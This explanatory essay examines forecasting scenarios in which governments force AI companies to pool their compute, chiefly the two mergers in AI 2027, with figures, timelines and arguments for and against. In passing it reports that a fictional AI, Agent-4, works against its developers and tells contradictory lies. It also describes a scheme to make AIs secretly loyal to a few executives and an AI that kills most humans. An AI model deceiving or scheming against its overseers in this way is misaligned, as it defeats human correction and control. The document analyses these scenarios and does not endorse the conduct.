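# Scenarios in which governments force AI companies to merge their computing power

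## What these scenarios are and the ideas they rely on

In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a US president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Cold War law, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

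In a forced merger, a government moves the computing power of several AI developers to one of them, by seizure, by compelled sale, or by a deal that the companies accept under threat of either. *AI 2027* contains two forced mergers, one in the United States and one in China. AI forecasters disagree about whether such a merger would speed up AI development much, and about whether a government would order one. Much of the disagreement is about the ideas these scenarios rely on, which this section explains.

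### Scenarios and other ways of looking ahead

A forecasting scenario is a story about the future that commits to one path, with dates, quantities and decisions, so that readers can point to where they think it goes wrong. AI 2027 criticizes most claims about the future as too vague to check. Its authors started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also planned to give prize money for the best rival scenarios.

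Each added detail makes a scenario less likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the podcast AXRP in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely course on big matters, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in particulars they knew were unlikely. They gave the specific goals that the AIs develop in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Lifland also described a problem with always writing down the most likely next step. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, a writer who goes month by month will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%. A forced merger is such an event. Few people would bet on one in any given month, but that alone is a poor reason to leave it out of a story that covers several years.

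Five people wrote *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, also worked on nearly all of it. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

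AI 2027 is presented as a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation", and its stated goal is accuracy. The story has two endings, which divide in October 2027 over whether OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against it. In the race branch, OpenBrain carries on, which seemed the most plausible course to its authors. They wrote the slowdown branch afterwards, by asking what would most likely happen instead if humans were to stay in control. The American merger happens in the slowdown branch. Before the branches divide, it is only a White House contingency plan. The prediction about the merger is therefore conditional, roughly that a government which had let its leading company slow down might well protect the lead this way. They say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch.

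A probability forecast, unlike a scenario, puts numbers on outcomes without describing how they come about. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives some examples for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, loosely, AI that can do the intellectual work people do. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, while a combination of two prediction markets gave a 50% chance by 2030. Such numbers are easy to average and score, but they leave out what a president might do in the meantime, which a scenario can include.

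Scenarios can also be scored, though more roughly. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events and found that they were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to pull its AI companies together, which did not appear to have happened. The group's members said they are not China experts, but thought they would probably have heard if it had. This is some evidence against the scenario's timing, but weaker evidence about whether governments would act later, under more pressure.

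A scenario can also depict a merger without proposing one. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since published *AI 2040*, a policy proposal in scenario form that it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan would delay superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, until 2040. According to Axios, it would also spread power across more companies and countries, which is close to the opposite of what the president does in *AI 2027*. A proposal should be judged by whether its results would be good and whether anyone could carry it out. The group seems close to the view that a forced merger is likely but would be a terrible idea.

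Tabletop exercises are games in which people play governments, companies and sometimes AIs, and decide turn by turn what their side does. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them. They are useful for learning which options occur to people under pressure, and they make players be specific. How often a move comes up in a game is weak evidence of how often it would come up in a real cabinet, since the players are volunteers, the organisers choose the starting position, and nobody has to face a court or an election afterwards.

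### What compute is for

Compute is the specialised computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025, close to Dean's projection.

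A developer needs compute for several things at once. Training runs produce the model. Experiments test ideas for making the next model better. Once AIs can do research themselves, running them takes compute too, and so does serving customers, who pay for much of the rest. Dean's guess at how a leading company divides its compute changes a lot over three years:

| Use | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 (race branch) |
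|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating artificial training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

The company's total grows from 250,000 H100-equivalents to 15 million over the same period, so the amount that goes to experiments rises about 500-fold. Dean calls this part of the work a best guess, and the 2024 column may be wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Some of the gap may come from differences in how each source separates training runs from experiments. If Epoch AI's figure is more accurate, the shift towards experiments started earlier and from a higher share than the table suggests.

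Experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas, matters most for the argument about mergers. Suppose a team has ten ideas for a better training method, and testing each one occupies a cluster of chips for a week. The tests would take ten weeks on one cluster and five weeks on two. Extra programmers would get the tests ready sooner but would not shorten the runs. In AI 2027, OpenBrain faces an extreme version of this problem by September 2027. It has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, but they speed up progress only about 50-fold because there is too little compute for their experiments. A company in that position could use its rivals' chips to run more experiments.

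People disagree about how much this limit matters. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, accepts that researchers need experiments but argues that smarter or faster researchers get more out of the same chips. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers are limited evidence because none of them had been in that situation, but they make it hard to treat compute as the only factor.

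### Takeoff and the progress multiplier

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans at every cognitive task. In the race branch of *AI 2027*, it lasts about nine months, from March 2027, when an AI surpasses the best human coders, to December, when AI reaches superintelligence.

In these scenarios, the progress multiplier is the measure of how many times faster a developer improves its AI software with AI help than it would without, using the same compute. A company that gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without has a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so a hundredfold speed-up in writing code gives a far smaller multiplier. Because it is a relative speed, a company with a multiplier of 100 reaches the easy discoveries 100 times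 sooner but also runs out of them 100 times sooner.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, use the multiplier to estimate how long takeoff will last. For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would take without AI, then shorten that time according to how much AI helps. They estimate that humans alone would take about four years to get from the best coder to the best researcher, with a 15% chance that there is no gap between the two. In their forecast, AI help multiplies progress by 5 at the start of this step and by 25 at the end, so the step takes a median of about 0.3 years in their simulation. Their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

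Kokotajlo and Lifland's method assumes a fixed supply of hardware, so it doesn't model the extra compute a developer would get from a merger. Lifland confirmed to AXRP that the developer in the model gets no new compute for training or experiments. The progress multiplier doesn't capture the effect of a merger either, because it compares progress with and without AI at equal compute, and extra chips would help in both cases. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* therefore gives no estimate of what OpenBrain gains when its share of world compute goes from 20% to 50%. The group's newer model does let compute grow.

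### One developer or several

Models of takeoff commonly rely on another simplification, the single-developer assumption that all the relevant compute and research belong to one actor. The takeoff forecast models "the leading AGI project", and its companion on timing, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, models the leading company. Modeling the leader does not strictly require the single-developer assumption, but readers make it when they treat the leader's speed as the speed of AI progress as a whole, or assume that its rivals don't affect the outcome.

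Nearly everything in the story happens at OpenBrain, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but they left the scenario as it was because reflecting this would have meant changes throughout. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that they could have predicted it from how widely compute was going to be spread.

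In their own supplement, Dean projected a crowded field at the end of 2027, with the leader using 20% of the world's AI compute, Google's AGI work 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. Events since then fit a crowded field better than they fit the story. Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, and *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace. Some scenario writers leave open how many companies will lead. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, sorts its scenarios partly by whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI.

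If several developers are close rivals, Lifland expects a smaller gap between what companies have internally and what the public can see, since no company could hold a model back for long without falling behind. Power would be less concentrated, but the race might be worse because American companies would be competing with each other as well as with China.

The single-developer assumption comes closest to being true in a forced merger. Five competitors stop, most of their chips go to OpenBrain, and their chief executives join the committee that oversees it. Even then, half the world's compute is outside OpenBrain, including the roughly 10% that belongs to DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company. A model of one developer with a fixed stock of chips can describe the merged company but not what the merger added.

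How seriously to take the scene depends on three questions. The first is how much compute would actually change hands, since companies rent many of their chips and use a large share of them to serve customers. The second is how much the added compute would speed up research. OpenBrain ends up with two and a half times its former share, but the speedup might be that large or far smaller. The third is whether a government would force the merger. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* is more cautious on this point than the scenario's most dramatic chapter. In it, Alexander does not expect governments to nationalise AI companies fully, and he compares the companies' likely position to that of uranium miners.

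## The two mergers in AI 2027, month by month

The Chinese merger comes first and takes more than a year, while the American one takes about a month. Each government acts because it thinks it is losing the race or soon will be.

The dates are approximate. According to a note now on the AI 2027 website, 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the story's pace. If the whole plot slowed by that much, the American merger would move from November 2027 to about spring 2029. At the 70–90% pace in the group's later update, it would fall in 2028.

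### China pools its compute

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100-equivalents, twice what it had a year earlier. Roughly half of the new supply is Huawei chips, and smugglers bring in most of the rest. DeepCent does impressive work with limited compute but is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader, who has long preferred factories to software companies, gives in to party hawks and begins to nationalise AI research.

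The companies first share ideas while they finish the jobs already running on their own chips. By the end of the year they also share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and split work between their datacentres. One campus might train a new model while another runs experiments. The best researchers gradually join a collective that DeepCent leads. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge new datacentre and secure housing and offices for the researchers.

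From mid-2026, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, including chips outside the zone. The zone itself fills more slowly because it depends on new chips. It holds 40% of Chinese compute by February 2027, about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 60% by August, about 5 million. By then nearly all new chips go there. DeepCent uses another 15% of the country's compute at other sites for less important jobs.

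Those August figures add up to 75%, although the main text of AI 2027 has almost all Chinese compute working for DeepCent. The lower figure fits the rest of the story better. In a footnote on the early stage of the merger, AI 2027 explains that much of China's compute runs recommendation systems and other everyday services, or sits in many small clusters, and that some companies don't want to hand over all of theirs. That reluctance is the only hint of resistance. The story mentions no law, price or court case, so the Chinese merger shows very little about how a government would get companies to comply.

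Pooling doesn't increase China's total compute. China's share of the world's supply falls from 12% to 10% by August 2027, because other countries add chips faster. Over the same period, DeepCent narrows OpenBrain's lead from six months to two. But in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an AI that roughly triples the speed of OpenBrain's research, and the theft may well explain more of DeepCent's gain than the merger does. Even after the theft, DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, with a progress multiplier of 10 against 25. AI 2027 attributes this mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute.

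Concentration also helps protect China's computing power. When the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks, they do no serious damage, partly because the zone has no outside network connections. But China's chips are of many different types, which makes them hard to link together, and its training code is slower and fails more often. Copies of the stolen Agent-2 fix most of this within a month or two. If an AI could not do that, pooled compute would probably take longer to become useful, in China or anywhere else.

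### How the American plan develops

In AI 2027, the US government gradually gets involved with OpenBrain. The Pentagon begins contracting the company for cyber work, data analysis and research in late 2026. In February 2027, before the theft, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to officials, who are most interested in its ability to hack. One cabinet member brings up nationalisation, but others think it is too early. A staffer writes a memo listing options from business as usual to full nationalisation.

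The president's advisers, who are technology industry leaders, warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president defers to them and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. The advisers have an obvious interest in the decision, but their worry is reasonable, since a government that takes over a company can drive away the people who made it valuable.

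The theft makes the White House less relaxed, and it places military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team. OpenBrain still keeps its political advantage. In July its American rivals, whose AIs are getting close to what OpenBrain had in January, push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has won over the president. By August, it is fairly clear that OpenBrain would benefit if the government decided to concentrate compute.

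That month, the White House draws up a contingency plan in case America's lead comes under threat. The government could use the DPA to take the datacentres of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort. The merger is the milder of the two options, which may help explain why officials find it acceptable.

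AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that the seizure would be a political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might win their cooperation by bringing them into the project. This is more or less what happens in November.

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain researchers warn that their newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against them. The White House, already worried about the company's growing power, expands OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive, but they back off after intense protests from employees. The protests show on a small scale what the advisers worried about in February, that staff can make a takeover difficult even when the government has more power than the company.

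The committee then has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race branch and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown branch.

### The November deal

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AIs to have the goals their developers intend. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in readable English so that people can check what it is planning.

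OpenBrain spent October training Safer-1, which is safer but weaker than Agent-4, the model it had in September. Safer-1's progress multiplier barely reaches 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 and 25 for OpenBrain in August. DeepCent was only two months behind even before this setback, and the August plan was made for this kind of situation.

The president negotiates with the heads of the other leading American AI companies. They want to keep their power, and they rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a form of "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The president then uses the DPA to carry out the closures and the sale.

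The August plan and the November deal both rely on the DPA. In August, officials are considering seizing the datacentres whether or not the companies agree, whereas the November deal is a compelled sale with the sellers' cooperation. OpenBrain pays for the compute, and the rival chief executives promise not to sue or to hold out for an enormous price.

For investors, the sale in AI 2027 is close to a seizure, because the payments are only token ones. The chief executives do much better. They give up assets that mostly belong to other people and gain influence for themselves, since they and many of their staff move into OpenBrain under a new governance structure. AI 2027 doesn't say whether the shareholders go along with this. It is also unclear how freely the executives agree, because they may know that the White House already has a plan to take the datacentres.

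American companies together have about 70% of the world's compute. The merger raises OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50%, so it moves 30 of the 50 percentage points that other American companies held. AI 2027 assumes that the remaining 20 points are too hard to gather and secure, sit in small clusters, or run critical applications. OpenBrain has access to its original 20% in collaboration with a large cloud provider, so not all of that compute is its own.

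The speed of the American merger is one of its least realistic features. China starts by sharing ideas in mid-2026 and has about three-quarters of its compute working for DeepCent a year later. In the United States, the president negotiates, closes five projects and moves 30% of the world's AI compute, all in November. OpenBrain has its full advantage by December. The story describes no American technical trouble like China's with its mixed chips. A faster transfer makes sense because American chips are more alike and OpenBrain has better AIs to help, but one month still seems very fast.

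### Who runs the merged project

The merger gives the rivals OpenBrain has absorbed a say in running OpenBrain. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and those rivals, and five to ten government officials. The president is a member and also oversees the whole structure. OpenBrain gains most of the compute but loses some of the independence it had largely kept under the October contract.

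Much of the committee's work is deciding who can give orders to the AIs. The full committee must now approve any change to the Spec, OpenBrain's written list of goals and rules for its models. Project leaders' orders override those of other staff, and orders formally approved by the committee override those of any single leader. Under the Spec, AIs must also refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later AIs. Every committee member can read the logs of all non-consumer conversations with the models, so that nobody can secretly use a superintelligent adviser against the others.

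These rules respond to the danger that someone in charge will try to take over the world, which some of them are fantasising about. An appendix to AI 2027 describes how one of them might do it, for example by making the AIs secretly loyal to a few executives and then waiting until the government and the military depend on those AIs. The merger makes this danger worse. Before November, five other American projects could at least have noticed such a plot and responded with their own AIs. Afterwards, the main safeguard is that the committee's members don't trust each other.

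That safeguard works fairly well in the story. During the 2028 election campaign, members who support different candidates argue about who may use the AI for political advice. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of principle and partly because any of them could go to the press. But the public knows little about the committee, and Congress has no control over it. AI 2027 says in another appendix that the committee must eventually give up its power or use it to subvert democracy, and it considers both outcomes plausible. A merger that goes well for safety research could therefore still end in a dictatorship.

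### What OpenBrain gets from the extra compute

In AI 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability by December 2027, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. In earlier years, a brilliant human team could make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas. AIs now do all the AI research on both sides, so the Chinese government has little hope of making up the difference that way.

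The president intends the merger to protect America's lead, but it also gives China more reason to attack while it still can, a risk that none of the multipliers measure. China's leaders increasingly fear that America will build a lead they can never overcome. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if they can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection body, but the two governments agree on nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls instead.

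OpenBrain recovers in the new year. Hundreds more alignment researchers join, and in January 2028 they finish Safer-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October and, in the story, has the goals its developers intended. DeepCent suspects that its own AI has the same problem as Agent-4 but can't risk a delay, so it picks a quick fix that doesn't work. By February OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead, with a multiplier of 200 for Safer-3 against 150 for DeepCent-1. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4.

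*AI 2027* attributes OpenBrain's new lead to its "massive compute advantage". If so, the extra compute seems to help only modestly, since OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent but a multiplier only a third higher. Some of the gap between 200 and 150 may also come from sabotage. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25% in December and 40% in February, while OpenBrain suffers less from Chinese attacks.

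The figures may also understate the gap, because progress multipliers leave out the direct benefit of extra chips, and OpenBrain has far more chips than DeepCent. However, AI 2027 sometimes seems to use multipliers as a simple ranking of who is faster, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this.

At these speeds, even a modest difference adds up quickly. A month of research at a multiplier of 200 equals nearly 17 years at the unaided pace, and a month at 150 equals 12.5 years. Yet in April, after five months of superior compute, the humans at OpenBrain still feel they have no time for more safety checks, because DeepCent is close behind.

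The advantage matters more in July, when the two countries' AIs negotiate directly. Safer-4 gets rights to most of the resources in space because it and its American partners are more powerful than DeepCent-2 and China. Compute is presumably a large part of that power, though AI 2027 doesn't separate it from America's other strengths.

### Comparing the two branches

The race branch of AI 2027 has no merger, and the DPA doesn't come up. The August plan was for a threatened lead, but in this branch OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and its lead over DeepCent grows from two months to three. China's leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. The government therefore has little reason to confront five large companies.

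| | Race branch | Slowdown branch |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Merger | None | November 2027 |
| OpenBrain's newest AI in November | Agent-5, designed by Agent-4 | Safer-1, weaker than Agent-4 |
| DeepCent's position | Three months behind in November | Level in December |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Ending | AI kills nearly all humans in 2030 | Humans survive, and a small committee has most of the power |

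OpenBrain reaches superintelligence four months earlier in the branch where it doesn't get its rivals' compute. This doesn't show that the merger slows OpenBrain down, because in the slowdown branch the company also gives up its best AI and starts again with a weaker one. The extra compute makes up for part of that loss. Isolating the merger's effect would require a third branch in which OpenBrain either slows down without a merger or races with one.

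The fairest available comparison starts when OpenBrain has equally capable AIs in both branches. Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4. In the race branch, OpenBrain takes about two months to get from that level to superintelligence, from October to December. In the slowdown branch it takes about three, from January to April, despite having two and a half times the share of world compute. The dates are only precise to the month, so the two periods could be equally long. But if compute were the main thing that determined speed, we would expect the slowdown branch to be faster.

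A likely explanation is that OpenBrain uses much of the compute it gained for safety. It has to build AIs that people or trusted older models can check, and it discards many misaligned versions on the way to Safer-2. One technique AI 2027 suggests is raising the share of compute for alignment training from 1% to as much as 40%. If OpenBrain does that, most of the added compute goes to safety. This is also the best argument for the merger within the story, since OpenBrain could not be nearly as careful if it had only 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent were so close behind.

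The December date for the race branch comes from a table in an appendix, which is another reason to treat these comparisons with caution. In the main text, Agent-5 is already far beyond any human at AI research in November, but only the chapter for mid-2028 describes it as far beyond human geniuses in every field. Judged by that passage alone, the race branch might not be ahead at all. The table is probably the better guide to the intended timeline because it gives explicit definitions and dates.

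In a footnote to the version of AI 2027 they posted on a forum, members of the AI Futures Project explain that the slowdown ending was the harder one to write, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The story needed some way for OpenBrain to slow down without losing to China, and the merger provides one. They may well think that a merger would work, but its success in the story is partly their choice and shouldn't count as independent evidence that it would.

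*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, keeps the merger but changes who benefits. In it, two American rivals start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. They merge voluntarily in October under the name of the larger one, Elaris Labs, and the smaller company's shareholders get a 40% stake. The government shuts down Agent-4, and China takes the lead. In November the president again uses the DPA, but this time to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose AI looks more trustworthy.

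## The case for pooling compute in scenarios and war games

People who expect a forced merger, or would accept one, give four main reasons for it. It would relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. It would end the race between American companies, so the leader could slow down for safety. It would bring the rivals' safety researchers into one project, and it would give spies fewer places to attack. Only the first reason concerns research speed, while the others concern keeping the lead or using it well.

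All four arguments appear in some form in AI 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made much of the same case in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, though he put far more weight on security than on speed.

### More compute for experiments

Once a company can copy its best AI researcher, skilled labour stops being scarce and experiment compute becomes the main limit. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder by March 2027, working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because experiment compute is limited and partly because extra coding brings diminishing returns. By June the company uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its AI and 25% to run experiments.

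A rival's chips would help here in a way that more AI workers would not. They would also help more directly, because AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to using more compute. Automated research speeds up only the algorithmic half, so in June, when OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, its overall progress is only about five times as fast.

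The merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute in one month. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 60-fold between 2024 and the end of 2027. At that rate, the same increase would normally take eight or nine months, about as long as the whole takeoff in the race branch.

This is a good reason to expect some speedup, but it's hard to tell how large. An AI 2027 appendix on treaties assumes that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's previous compute would do research roughly 5% as fast. That implies a returns exponent (the power to which experiment compute is raised in a formula for research speed) of 1, so doubling the compute doubles the speed. By the same rule, OpenBrain's research would go 2.5 times as fast after the merger, and five times as fast as DeepCent's while their AIs are equally good. Yet OpenBrain pulls ahead only slowly in the story.

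Spending on safety could explain some of that. The 5% figure also looks like a rough illustration. It describes a drastic cut, which would take away the chips that run the AI researchers as well as those used for experiments. With an exponent of 0.5, the merger would make research about 1.6 times as fast.

This argument is in some tension with the fast takeoff that makes a merger seem urgent. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects smarter researchers to get more out of a fixed stock of chips, with gains that compound into superintelligence in about a year. The better that works, the less OpenBrain needs other companies' chips. If compute limits research almost completely, a merger is more useful, but takeoff is slower and the government has less reason to hurry. A merger can be moderately useful and takeoff moderately fast, which is roughly the position in *AI 2027*, but the strongest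 versions of the two claims are incompatible.

### Room to slow down

A company that pauses to check whether its AI is safe loses ground to competitors that don't. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that developers may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but he doesn't expect rival companies to manage this without coordination. He imagines decision-makers wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because alignment tests are ambiguous, while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. In a merged project one body can make that decision, whereas five or six separate companies would each have to trust the others to wait.

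This is a reason for going slower. A merged project might well reach superintelligence later than separate companies would have, and people who make this argument would count that as a success as long as China didn't get there first.

How much time a merger gains the leading company depends on which rival is closest behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are about six months behind it in the summer of 2027 and China's DeepCent is only two months behind, so removing the American companies as competitors gives OpenBrain little extra time.

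The domestic race matters much more in the AI Futures Project's later scenario about Elaris, where the American companies are close together and DeepCent starts more than six months behind. By August, OpenBrain uses 3% of its compute for safety, Elaris uses 7%, and NeuroMorph, the smaller company that later joins Elaris, uses 9%. By November, the enlarged Elaris uses 20%.

That increase seems to support the argument, but the scenario's author put little emphasis on race pressure, because OpenBrain spends only 3% on safety in *AI 2027* even though its lead there is more comfortable. He attributes the increase to a strong response from the public and the government, who have already seen powerful AIs at work, including one that caused four deaths in a hospital. If he's right, a merger makes it easier to be cautious but won't lead to caution unless someone wants it.

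### Bringing the safety researchers together

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has very few people who could catch a deceptive AI. About ten researchers in its secure project have at least a year's experience aligning superhuman AI. The first outside researchers to join increase that expertise fivefold, and hundreds more people join after the merger.

The newcomers add little labour, because by then the AIs in AI 2027 do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. The humans read the experiment reports and argue about whether the next AI is safe, because they don't fully trust the AIs to judge that. It helps here that the newcomers belong to different schools of thought, since colleagues who have worked together for years are likely to share blind spots.

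This argument seems right, but companies could get much of the benefit without merging. In AI 2027, the first outsiders arrive a month before the merger, after OpenBrain has vetted them. During the summer in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of AIs, well before the two companies combine. Alexander suggests in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if companies published their safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe), the number of people checking them might rise from tens to hundreds.

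A merger would still have some advantages over these alternatives. Rivals' staff could work directly with the secret models, and their employers would no longer have a commercial reason to hold anything back. That could matter a lot if there were only weeks to check a new AI. This argument is mostly about whether the result can be trusted, although more reviewers might also help a cautious project finish sooner.

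### Fewer places to guard

Situational Awareness treats security as almost enough on its own to justify a government project. If China can copy the leading model, America loses its lead no matter how fast its research is. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect itself from an all-out espionage effort. To do so, the company would need help from the intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and physical protection for its datacentres. Gladstone AI's 2025 proposal for a national superintelligence project makes the same argument.

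Merging the companies into one project helps protect models from theft, because a spy who faces six companies near the frontier can pick the most careless. A merged project also has fewer systems to defend. But it takes in much of the staff of five other companies, any of whom could be an insider threat. In AI 2027, attackers use an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2 in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

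Pooling can also slow a project down. In AI 2027, centralization gives DeepCent a single point of failure, so the company has to work more cautiously and add checks. Pooling might protect a lead well against theft but rather poorly against military attack, because a concentrated project is an attractive target. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Iranian drones hit a major Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates about a month after Elaris receives OpenBrain's compute.

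### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known forecast of a government AGI project published before *AI 2027*. He expects one to be under way by 2027 or 2028, and presents this mainly as a prediction. He calls the project inevitable but leaves open whether it will be any good.

In his account, officials ignore the problem for a long time and then act suddenly. Around 2026 or 2027, a frightening demonstration makes them take it seriously. An AI might hack critical systems or help novices make biological weapons. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI companies could have the same effect.

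Aschenbrenner compares this to the spring of 2020, when Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb project also began badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and a full-scale effort started only in December 1941. These are reasonable examples of governments reacting late and then spending heavily. But making companies hand their main business to a competitor is a different kind of act, and these examples offer little evidence about it.

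Situational Awareness allows for outright nationalisation but expects a gentler arrangement, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud providers, the AI companies and the government might form a joint venture, and the leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original), much as companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. If "voluntarily" means agreeing under pressure, this is a forced merger in the broad sense, but the essay doesn't work out the legal details. Congress would provide trillions of dollars and some oversight. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar cluster. After the dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

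Aschenbrenner expects AIs to begin rapidly improving AI by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. He thinks a hundred million AGIs would make a decade's progress in a year, but he attributes this tenfold speedup to automated research and doesn't estimate how fast the companies would go if they stayed separate. He does want the project to pool compute and "use every GPU we can find" so that it beats authoritarian governments with time to spare. But his main arguments for the project are about security, safety and who should be in command. He thinks no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

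*Situational Awareness* gives a reason to doubt the speed of the merger in *AI 2027*. It argues that the government should step in early because it will need a couple of years to tighten security, prepare officials and build a merged lab that works, and that waiting until the middle of takeoff would be far more chaotic. In *AI 2027* the government waits until then, and the merged company is ready in a month.

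### Other scenarios

Forced mergers seem to be uncommon in the scenarios published since *AI 2027*. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's own scenario about Elaris, whose author had help from two of the people behind *AI 2027* and deliberately kept the same timeline. The two stories are far from independent, so their agreement that a president would use the Defense Production Act shouldn't add much confidence that one would.

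The Elaris story depicts a larger effect. The United States is behind when Elaris receives most of OpenBrain's compute in November 2027. More than 300,000 automated researchers then work on Elaris's AI, and by early December the United States has narrowly regained the lead, although it has also promised 15% of its AI compute to other countries in the meantime. This looks like the best fictional case for pooling compute. But DeepCent had stopped running its stolen copies of Agent-4 in late October, which probably slowed it down, and the scenario doesn't separate the effect of that slowdown from the effect of pooling.

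Some work starts by assuming a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, and suggests that the DPA might provide the authority. It also cites a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Such work can show what a centralised project would need to do to be safe, but it isn't evidence that there will be one or that it would be fast.

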